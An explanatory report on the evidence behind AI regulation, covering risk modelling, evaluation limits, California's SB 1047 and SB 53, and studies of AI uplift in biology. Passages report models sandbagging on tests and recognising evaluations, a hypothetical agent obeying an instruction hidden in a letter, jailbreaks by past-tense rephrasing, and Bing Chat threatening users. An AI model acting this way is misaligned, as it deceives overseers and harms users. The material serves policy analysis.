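# Evidence for AI regulation: risk assessments, incident data and threat models

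## What evidence about AI risk is, and why regulators lack it

Evidence about AI risk consists of the tests, trials, records and estimates that governments use to judge how much harm artificial intelligence could do and where defences against that harm are weak. Most of it concerns general-purpose AI models, which can write text, produce computer code and do many other tasks, and especially frontier models, the most capable of these at any given time. An AI agent is a general-purpose AI system that can use tools and act on a computer with little supervision. Private companies build nearly all frontier models and design most of the safety tests for them, so regulators who want to write a rule, or check whether an existing one works, have to start with evidence that others chose to collect.

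Two international groups of scientists surveyed this evidence in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025, published its *Preliminary Report* in July. Both groups describe large gaps in the evidence and mostly agree on the causes.

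### Hazard, threat, vulnerability and risk

Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent an account on its computers. The agent reads incoming letters, books appointments and updates the record of which drugs each patient takes. A hazard is a property or situation that could lead to harm. The most obvious one here is the agent's ability to change drug records, which is a hazard even if nobody ever abuses it. A threat is an actor or process that could turn the hazard into harm, such as a criminal gang seeking a ransom, or a botched merger of duplicate files that leads the agent to assign one patient's prescriptions to another. The term *threat source* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers both deliberate and accidental threats.

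A vulnerability is a weakness through which a threat can cause harm. The agent may follow an instruction that the gang has hidden in a referral letter, because it does not reliably distinguish the text it reads from the instructions it should follow. NIST's *vulnerability* entry also covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, so it is a vulnerability if no member of staff checks overnight changes to the records, and a regulator who tests only the model will miss it.

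Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international safety standard and also gives an older one, which requires a statement of risk to include a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The scenario is a threat model, which states who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, against whom and with what result. Touzet and colleagues use that term only for cases with a hostile actor, while Bengio and colleagues also apply it to systems that cause harm in other ways. The wider sense is useful, as the example of the hospital's muddled files shows.

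Once the steps carry probabilities and the outcome carries a loss, the threat model becomes a risk model. With invented figures for the ransom gang, the hospital's might run as follows:

P(harm in a year) = P(attempt) × P(instruction gets through, given an attempt) × P(nobody notices in time, given that it got through) = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01

If the harm would cost £5 million, the expected loss is £50,000 a year. The words "given that" matter a good deal here, because success at one step can change the odds of success at the next. If only skilled gangs get an instruction through, and skilled gangs are also good at staying hidden, the last figure might be 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the expected loss would rise to £90,000. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies of this kind. An average also hides the difference between a certain small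 loss every year and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster. The two can have the same expected cost, but few health ministers would regard them as the same problem.

### What a regulator asks, and what can answer

A regulator needs different kinds of evidence to answer different questions about such a system, and each kind supports a narrower conclusion than it first appears to.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence cannot show alone |
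|---|---|---|
| What can the system do? | Capability evaluation: a test of abilities under stated conditions | That anyone will come to harm, or that an ability the test missed is absent |
| What does it tend to do? | Behavioural tests; logs of agents at work | That it will behave the same way in another setting |
| Who would misuse it, and by what steps? | Threat model | How likely the steps are |
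| How much would it help them? | Uplift trial: people with AI help against a comparison group | How many people would try, or how they would fare at steps outside the trial |
| How well do the safeguards hold? | Safeguard evaluation: an attempt to defeat the protective measures | That no other attack will succeed |
| What has already happened? | Incident record | How common the harm is, or what a stronger model would do |
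| How bad could it get? | Expert forecast; risk model | More than its assumptions and inputs support |

Capability evaluations make up most of the available evidence. Developers who publish anything about risk mostly publish these, because tests cost far less than trials with human participants and produce a number. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that an assessment of what a model can do does not by itself express a risk. Touzet and colleagues make the same point by treating a capability score as one input to the calculation above. A test might establish that the hospital's agent can write working attack code, but not whether its account can reach other machines or whether anyone wants to attack this hospital.

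*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which grew out of workshops convened by the European Commission's AI Office, gives criteria for judging how informative a test is. A realistic test reflects the conditions and constraints of actual use, which for the hospital means real letters with typing errors and a record system that sometimes fails. A specific test bears on a step in the harm under study; general skill at chemistry questions has little to do with drug records. A sensitive test registers a meaningful change in performance, but tests lose this sensitivity quickly. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the best models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% by mid-2026. At that level, the test can barely distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

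Other gaps come from what testers choose to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with scoring rules). The analysis found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, the abilities that matter most to whether people could lose control of a system. It covered only benchmarks, so purpose-built tests may fill part of the gap. More broadly, the paper argues that evaluations of agents give a directional signal but not a precise one, and that published results often omit information readers need to judge their reliability, such as whether two graders would agree on the same run. In medicine, a measurement without evidence that the instrument works would count as incomplete.

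How a system tends to behave can differ from what it is capable of. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. This kind of result is more worrying for the hospital because it involves no attacker, and a buyer who compared scores would have had no warning.

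Evaluators usually test safeguards by red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as adversaries and try to get past them. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find a weakness proves much less, because the result depends on who was on the team, how many rounds they had, and what tools and access they could use. Bengio and colleagues state that an absence of identified risks does not mean that the risks are low.

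Uplift trials come closest to the kind of evidence most valued in medicine. One group attempts a task with the AI system and another attempts it with, say, only the internet, and the difference between their results is the uplift. The trial measures uplift only for those participants, that task and that model. Incident records, by contrast, describe real-world events, but nobody controls which events are recorded. Ten reports of agents corrupting hospital records could mean ten cases among a hundred hospitals or among fifty thousand. Definitions also differ on whether an event that caused no harm counts as an incident.

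Forecasts address questions that the other methods leave unanswered, and how much they disagree is also informative. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports estimates of AI's contribution to productivity that range from under 1% over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output in a scenario of full automation. Forecasters of rare catastrophes have less data than economists, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to agree more closely.

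### Why a model is harder to inspect than a bridge or a drug

Engineers certify bridges and regulators license medicines even though evidence is limited in every safety-critical field. An engineer checking a bridge has drawings, knows the strength of the steel, and can calculate how the bridge will respond to a load it has never carried. A frontier model has no equivalent of the drawings. Developers choose a training objective, such as predicting the next word in a text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until the predictions improve. Nobody writes the rule that the hospital's agent uses to decide that a sentence in a letter is an order. Touzet and colleagues conclude that developers lack a first-principles blueprint of their own systems. The training objective also captures only part of what developers want, because a model can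 predict text well without being helpful or accurate.

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's weights directly, but their methods so far rest on large simplifying assumptions. Bengio and colleagues warn that these methods can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Other safety-critical industries often require a guarantee that the failure rate is below a stated figure, which computer scientists cannot yet give for AI.

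This opacity is only part of the explanation. On the page that presents the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warns that "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand," which is too strong if taken literally. Regulators have licensed drugs whose mechanism nobody had fully worked out, because a trial can show that a drug works well enough without showing how. Trials can do this because patients later take the same molecule that was tested, for a stated condition and at a stated dose, and because the molecule does not act differently when it is being observed. All of these conditions hold less well for general-purpose AI.

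People use a general-purpose model for an open-ended range of tasks, and any test covers only a sample of them. Suppose the hospital tests its agent on 1,000 letters and the agent handles all of them safely. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which drops below 5% only once p exceeds about 0.3%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with three failures in every thousand letters, or six a day at a hospital that receives 2,000 letters daily. Even this assumes that the test letters resemble the real ones, and an attacker will search for a letter that works rather than pick one at random. Researchers have got past models' safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense, and protections also tend to be weaker in languages that were rare in the training data.

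Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In experiments, some have performed below their true ability on tests, which is known as sandbagging. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that a model might do this on a person's instructions or without any. How often it happens outside experiments is unclear, and Bengio and colleagues caution that laboratory findings on misleading behaviour may not carry over to deployment. Even if sandbagging is rare, a low score on a dangerous task could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it underperformed, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. This problem most affects reassuring results, which are usually the basis for deciding to release a model.

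AI systems also change while regulators study them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If a law takes two years to pass and the trend holds, the systems in use when it takes effect will handle tasks roughly 11 to 64 times as long as those its drafters had in mind. This extrapolates from one family of tasks and may not hold. But the mismatch between the pace of lawmaking and that of AI development has already caused problems for rules that use the computing power spent on training to identify which models need scrutiny. Developers have since learned to raise performance by using more computing power when a model is in use, which these rules do not count.

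Finally, developers hold the records of what data went into training, what went wrong along the way, how the model did on internal tests and, for models that run on their own servers, what users have asked of it. Some laws compel disclosure, but according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, government experts mostly receive only the test data that developers choose to share. Drug and aircraft makers face a kind of independent assessment that AI developers do not. Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including protecting trade secrets and the security of the model, but secrecy also deprives outsiders of useful evidence. For instance, researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge, so knowing what the data contained would help outsiders judge what the model can do.

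Outsiders also cannot easily reproduce the work. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies keep internal systems that are more capable than anything the public can use. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do allow independent study, but their developers cannot see what people do with the copies and have no logs to hand over. Competition also discourages further testing, since a company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to one that does not.

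### The evidence dilemma

Regulators therefore face a timing problem that both international surveys call the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues write that acting too early may entrench measures that turn out to be ineffective or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but might not have it until it is too late to make them.

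The two statements are similar but not equivalent. Bengio and colleagues warn of both needless or misguided rules and unchecked harm. The UN panel mentions only the risk of acting too late, and a reader who took its wording alone might conclude that acting quickly has no drawbacks. Their agreement should not count as two independent verdicts, because Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the first body and co-chairs the second. Neither body tells governments which error to prefer, since their mandates keep them from prescribing policy. Legislatures have had to settle for themselves the dispute over how much evidence to require before making a rule.

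The case for acting early or waiting also depends on the harm. Bengio and colleagues judge the evidence robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but the evidence for dangers that depend on future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. The downsides of acting early are also hard to estimate, because regulators know little about whether their remedies work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts over 40 types of instrument for governing AI and finds that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness.

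Part of the delay comes from gaps in scientific understanding and part from developers not disclosing what they know, and a law can do far more about disclosure. Legislators can't set a deadline for explaining why the hospital's agent obeyed a hidden instruction if nobody knows yet. But if the developer saw the same failure in its own tests six months earlier and kept the result to itself, a duty to report would have given regulators that evidence. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to implement such measures, including safety evaluations, published safety protocols, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Bengio and colleagues consider this progress, but regard its practical value as uncertain while the measures are so new.

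## California's frontier AI law: how much evidence a rule should wait for

California's legislature has passed two bills on frontier AI models, each with a different answer to how much evidence a rule should wait for. Senate Bill 1047, passed in August 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The governor vetoed it a month later, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to publish how they assess the danger but sets no limit of its own on what they may release. During that year, researchers published arguments about how strong the evidence must be before a government acts, and several of them helped write the report on which the second law draws.

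### SB 1047 and the case against it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Independent auditors would have checked each developer every year from 2026, and developers would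 have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

Besides requiring tests and records, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm. The Attorney General could have sued over a violation that did damage or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum civil penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, that would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, plus damages.

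The legislature set out little evidence for these measures. In the bill's findings, it declared that future AI "may also have the potential" to help create novel threats such as biological weapons, but it cited no study or incident. It treated a plausible future capability as enough reason to legislate, and used the amount of computing power as a proxy for danger. A better defence of the bill, which the findings do not give, is that the ban applied only to models with an unreasonable risk. Legislators therefore did not need to know that any particular model was dangerous, because developers would have had to determine that for each model. But the bill did not quantify "unreasonable", so a developer with ambiguous test results might have learned only in court that it had misjudged the risk.

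Opponents focused on the lack of evidence, and people made similar arguments well beyond California. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several of them. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to the governor that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep to existing rules until researchers understood the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to any estimate of the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at nearly all mental tasks), because there are no past data to calibrate it against.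 Lofgren's objection would apply to a rule on any catastrophe that has not yet happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's is harder to answer, because waiting would not produce the missing data unless the disaster happened.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom (2024), accepted part of this. In his veto message he agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he refused to settle for a measure without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He was asking for evidence of where the technology was heading, which is a less demanding standard than evidence of casualties. He also complained that the bill selected models by cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, in which case the public might have a false sense of security. He may well be right,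 but this was a prediction about harms nobody had observed, and he offered no trajectory analysis for it either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that it was "patently absurd" to suggest the bill lacked empirical support, and pointed to the leading AI experts who had helped craft it.

### From the working group to SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, the governor announced that he would work with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, as quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li was hardly a neutral choice, since Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters* lists her among the bill's critics. She and two co-leads delivered the report in June 2025. In *The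 California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take no side on any bill, but they accept historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as observed harm.

Bommasani and colleagues write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm. This is true, but that prediction rests on well-tested physics, and they call the scientific foundations of AI immature. They treat this as a reason to admit more kinds of evidence than medicine usually does. That is reasonable if the alternative is to decide without any evidence, but the lack of a trial does not make a simulation more reliable.

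The working group sorts AI risks into two groups by strength of evidence, following an earlier edition of the international report that Bengio chairs. Evidence of harm is clear for scams, sexual imagery made without consent, bias, unreliable output and breaches of privacy. It is unclear but growing for large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control over AI systems. Both California bills mainly address risks in the second group, for which evidence had grown since the veto. Google stated that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for assisting serious cyberattacks, and Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both companies were reporting findings about their own products, so the trajectory analysis that the governor wanted depended in good part on facts that developers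 could have withheld.

SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), addresses that dependence. The legislature's findings cite the working group and repeat several of its principles almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues name whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency, but the findings leave out third-party evaluation. The act's duties are consistent with that omission, since a large developer has to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments but does not have to involve any.

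| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Before release | Test the model; withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a transparency report; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
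| Safety plan | Written protocol that meets a duty of reasonable care | Published framework, with thresholds that the developer chooses |
| Outside check | Annual independent audit | Disclosure of how far outsiders took part |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

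The legislature's account of the danger barely changed between the bills. In SB 53 it refers to "concern" that advanced systems could have catastrophic capabilities, which is hardly firmer than the earlier bill's "potential", although it could now cite the working group and testimony from hearings. This evidence was enough because SB 53 needed less support. The law rests mainly on the claim that developers' voluntary reports are too inconsistent to rely on, which anyone can check by reading them.

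Besides requiring publication, the act requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so its promises become enforceable. The developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

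The legislature also kept a threshold based on computing power, the feature Newsom had criticised most. It conceded that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and told the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom still called the act a blueprint for other states.

### The argument for a high standard

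Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers, Li among them, had published a short statement on how much proof AI policy needs. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, refer directly to the dispute over SB 1047 and place themselves between people who want strong regulation against extreme risks and people who want none. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, also a lead writer for the governor's working group, developed the idea with a larger group in 2025 and explained it in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). Taken together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

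1. A policy that commits a government heavily may do more harm than good if lawmakers do not clearly understand the risk it addresses.
2. Such a policy therefore needs strong evidence of the risk.
3. For some AI risks, scientific understanding is still very limited.
4. Governments can speed up the production of evidence, for example by requiring transparency, encouraging outside tests before release and protecting researchers who test in good faith.
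5. So policy should first produce evidence, while experts work out in advance which measures should follow from which findings.

The advance planning is the most useful part. People who disagree about how likely a large AI-enabled cyberattack is may still agree on what the state should do once a model shows a specified capability, and settling this early removes one excuse for delay. Bommasani and colleagues call the plan a blueprint, and they allow either a capability or a demonstrated harm to trigger a response, so the state could meet their high standard and act before anyone is harmed.

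But they define neither "highly committal" policy nor the "high evidentiary standard" it should meet. A start-up might consider an annual audit highly committal, while a bank might consider it routine. Casper and colleagues call the statement's milestones unworkably vague and note that one of them, a taxonomy of AI risks, arguably already existed. If nobody can tell when the evidence is good enough, people can keep asking for more indefinitely, even about harms that researchers have already documented. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, as denying that there was massive evidence of discrimination by AI, although the governor's working group counts bias among the harms with clear evidence.

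The opening premise also leaves out half of the evidence dilemma, which is the harm that a mistaken delay can do. The 2024 statement partly allows for this by calling for early-warning systems, but these help only if they give a legislature enough time to act.

### Why the existing evidence may mislead

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable to policy, but they argue that a government that acts only on existing evidence will inherit the biases of the people who produced it. Some of those biases come from selective disclosure. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the fault but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, so other developers and regulators could learn little from the episode.

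Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile remarks about a social group, but subtler bias in how it describes people persists and is harder to detect. A regulator who counted hostile remarks would conclude that the problem had gone away. There may be nothing to count when a harm has no precedent. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the same calculation as for the hospital's letters, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level. But the engineers also had safety warnings, and the run of successes led them to neglect these, so the case supports taking warnings seriously before an accident more than acting without evidence.

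Casper and colleagues also raise the question of who pays for the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference, and Casper and colleagues cite a study in which a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point taken money from, or worked for, big technology companies. They add that five of the seventeen people behind the 2024 statement, including Li, had company affiliations that it did not list. A later note acknowledged that there were unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The complaint about disclosure is fair, and a policymaker might well have read the statement differently with the affiliations attached, but it does not refute any of the premises. Two of the five, Li and Percy Liang, later helped with the working group's report, which favours requiring companies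 to publish more.

In their reply, Casper and colleagues print a passage from Lofgren's letter beside two older ones and invite readers to guess which is which. In one, from 1965, a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In the other, from 1990, Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it shows only that such language can be used to delay action, not that it was used that way in 2024. The dangers they list (tobacco, acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and climate change) all turned out to be real, and a fair test of calls for patience would also count warnings that proved wrong.

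The governor's working group also uses tobacco and energy as examples, but notes that AI companies may have different motives. In its energy example, the industry had documented climate risks internally, which bears closely on AI. Waiting longer would not have made those documents public, but a duty to disclose might have.

### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues base their remedy on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that weak evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to require a label, because the label supplies information that people lack.

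This also offers a defence of the threshold in SB 53, whether or not the governor had it in mind. If a crude threshold triggers a ban, the state may block a harmless model, whereas if it triggers a report, the company only has to do some unnecessary paperwork. Neither law would cover a small but dangerous model.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for process regulation. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risk and require developers to register frontier models. Developers would document each system's basic features and intended behaviour, their own risk assessments, independent assessments, plans to reduce risk, monitoring after release, security measures, computing resources and any shutdown procedures. The authorities would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its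 peers. The remaining goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and require incident reports.

In February 2025 they compared seven jurisdictions against this list. The European Union had adopted nine of the goals in full and five in part, China three and six, and South Korea three and five. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States at federal level each had an institute but no other measures in force, and Brazil's measures were all still proposals. The comparison covers only what governments have adopted or proposed, so it cannot show whether EU regulators learn more with a statute than UK regulators do without one.

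No jurisdiction had adopted the goal of letting courts compare developers' documents. SB 1047 would have let courts do this by making the quality of a developer's safety protocol, compared with those of its peers, relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Much of the vetoed bill was process regulation, including its test records and 72-hour reports. Weak evidence of catastrophe was no reason to reject those parts, but the legislature tied them to a ban on release, which exposed them to an objection that applied mainly to the ban.

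Procedural and substantive rules can overlap. A duty to test a model for three months before release governs how a developer works, but it also keeps the product off the market during that time. A compulsory audit becomes a substantive rule if developers may not sell a model that fails it. Lawmakers therefore still have to estimate the burden each rule would impose, whichever category it belongs to.

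### What disclosure costs and what it yields

The two camps mostly agree on rules that produce evidence. Bommasani and colleagues favoured transparency requirements and adverse event reporting in 2024, although their critics object that they gave regulators no particular role. In July 2025 Bommasani told Stanford HAI that the desire for evidence had at times stymied governance, which is close to the critics' own thesis. The camps still disagree about imposing burdensome limits before anyone has been harmed. Bommasani and colleagues want strong evidence for any heavy commitment, while Casper and colleagues would allow a limit based on weaker evidence but do not specify when it would be justified.

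They are also too quick to dismiss the burden of disclosure. They call the risk of unintended paperwork practically negligible beside the societal-scale risks of AI, but it should be compared with only the part of those risks that the paperwork removes, which could be small. Their better point is that leading developers had already committed to some of the most burdensome practices on the list, though this also limits what a law adds. Under SB 53, a developer can comply by including the required information in the model documentation it already publishes. The 2024 statement treats the balance between usefulness and overhead as a matter for further study.

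Another worry is that disclosure leads to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers concluded from the information that they needed to do more, and that a democracy should not protect itself from such information. This reply is sound but incomplete, because a company can reasonably fear that officials will misread a technical report.

A developer could also satisfy the law with documents that convey very little. SB 53 requires summaries and permits redactions to protect trade secrets and security. The developer has to keep the unredacted version for five years, but the act lacks the clause in SB 1047 that would have let the Attorney General see it on request. A penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

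Casper and colleagues expect outside scrutiny to keep developers honest in these documents, because developers have a reason to improve their safety practices when the public and the courts can compare them. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer might later find the record. A duty to publish the results of risk assessments could strengthen that motive and lead a company to look less hard for dangers, unless the law also prescribes which assessments it must carry out. SB 53 largely leaves that choice to the company.

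### What evidence three different rules would need

Suppose a state is considering three rules for the model behind the hospital's agent, which thousands of other hospitals have also started to use. The feared harm is a hidden instruction that corrupts drug records across the country, at a loss L of £1 billion. A rule costs C and removes a share e of the expected loss. If p is the probability of the harm without the rule, the rule pays for itself when

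p × e × L > C, or p > C / (e × L)

With invented figures, the required probabilities are far apart:

| Rule | Cost | Share of expected loss removed | Probability of harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report failures | £0.2 million | 5% | 0.4% |
| Mandatory audit | £2 million | 20% | 1% |
| Ban on release | £300 million | 90% | 33% |

The reporting duty removes some of the loss because hospitals that hear of a failure can guard against it. One documented test in which a hidden instruction got through could plausibly justify the duty, if there is also good reason to think the developer holds failure records that hospitals cannot see. The audit requires only a slightly higher probability, but it also requires evidence that developers' reports are unreliable and that auditors' tests are good enough to catch the failures those reports omit. Outside testers might, for instance, have found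 failures missing from the published results. Without such evidence, the audit certificate might reassure hospitals without reason.

A capability score alone could not support a probability as high as one in three. Before banning release, the state would want realistic trials in which hidden instructions defeated the safeguards, evidence that someone intended to attack hospitals in this way, and reason to think that staff would not notice in time. It would also have to show that a cheaper measure, such as denying the agent permission to change drug records, would not be enough. If the audit is already in force, the ban costs an additional £298 million and removes a further 70% of the loss, so the probability needed to justify it rises to 43%.

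These figures depend heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss were £100 billion, the ban would break even at a probability of 0.33%, which is lower than the reporting duty needed with the smaller loss. Someone who takes losses of that size seriously can therefore accept quite weak evidence as enough for a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection matters most here, because nobody can tell a probability of 0.33% from one of 0.03% without past data. At 0.03%, the ban would cost about eleven times what it saved, while the reporting duty would still be worth having.

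## Biological weapons: testing whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

When California's legislators named biological weapons in SB 1047, researchers had already begun to test a narrower claim, that an AI system lets someone with almost no laboratory training do work they could not do with the internet alone. Their methods range from exams for the model to a randomised trial in which novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, though even the trial's tasks fell well short of making a weapon.

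### Exam scores, chatbot transcripts and written plans

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built the Virology Capabilities Test from 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help. The models evidently know a good deal of practical virology, but the score is a poor measure of the ability to do the work, because the experts who averaged 22% run such experiments for a living. The test also doesn't measure whether a user can ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and carry out the instructions by hand.

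*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology questions, some with language models and some with only the internet, and found that AI made their answers 4.16 times as accurate. The critical essay *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, which was higher than the experts' score but only about half that of the latest models working alone. Some of that gap may exist because those models are newer than the ones the novices used, but novices probably also miss some of the information a model could provide because of how they ask for it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a general-purpose model can now supply expertise that used to be a natural barrier to hazardous experiments, but their evidence covers only the expertise that people can use on a computer.

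In expert red-teaming, the user already knows the subject. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises New York Times reporting that several chatbots gave detailed answers about turning pathogens into weapons to biosecurity experts who test products for AI companies. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said of one chatbot, "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it." That is worrying, because not knowing what to ask is one of a novice's main handicaps. But Relman could tell whether the answers were sound, and a novice might not. The transcripts also lack a comparison group, so they do not show how much of the content a search engine would have supplied. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm, but transcripts cannot establish that either.

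Other researchers asked people to write plans for an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a study in which Soice and colleagues had three small groups of students with no scientific training try this with chatbots. The study had no control group working without a chatbot. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, then divided 45 people into teams and gave randomly chosen teams a language model as well as the internet. Judges did not score those teams' plans significantly higher than the other teams' plans. Each team produced only one plan, so the comparison had fewer than 45 results. A good plan also does not show that anyone on the team could carry it out.

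### A trial at the laboratory bench

Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were short, had ten participants or fewer, or both. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The participants were 153 people recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

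The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks with low-risk materials. The three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) together model the central part of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were using a pipette accurately and measuring RNA. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method themselves and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

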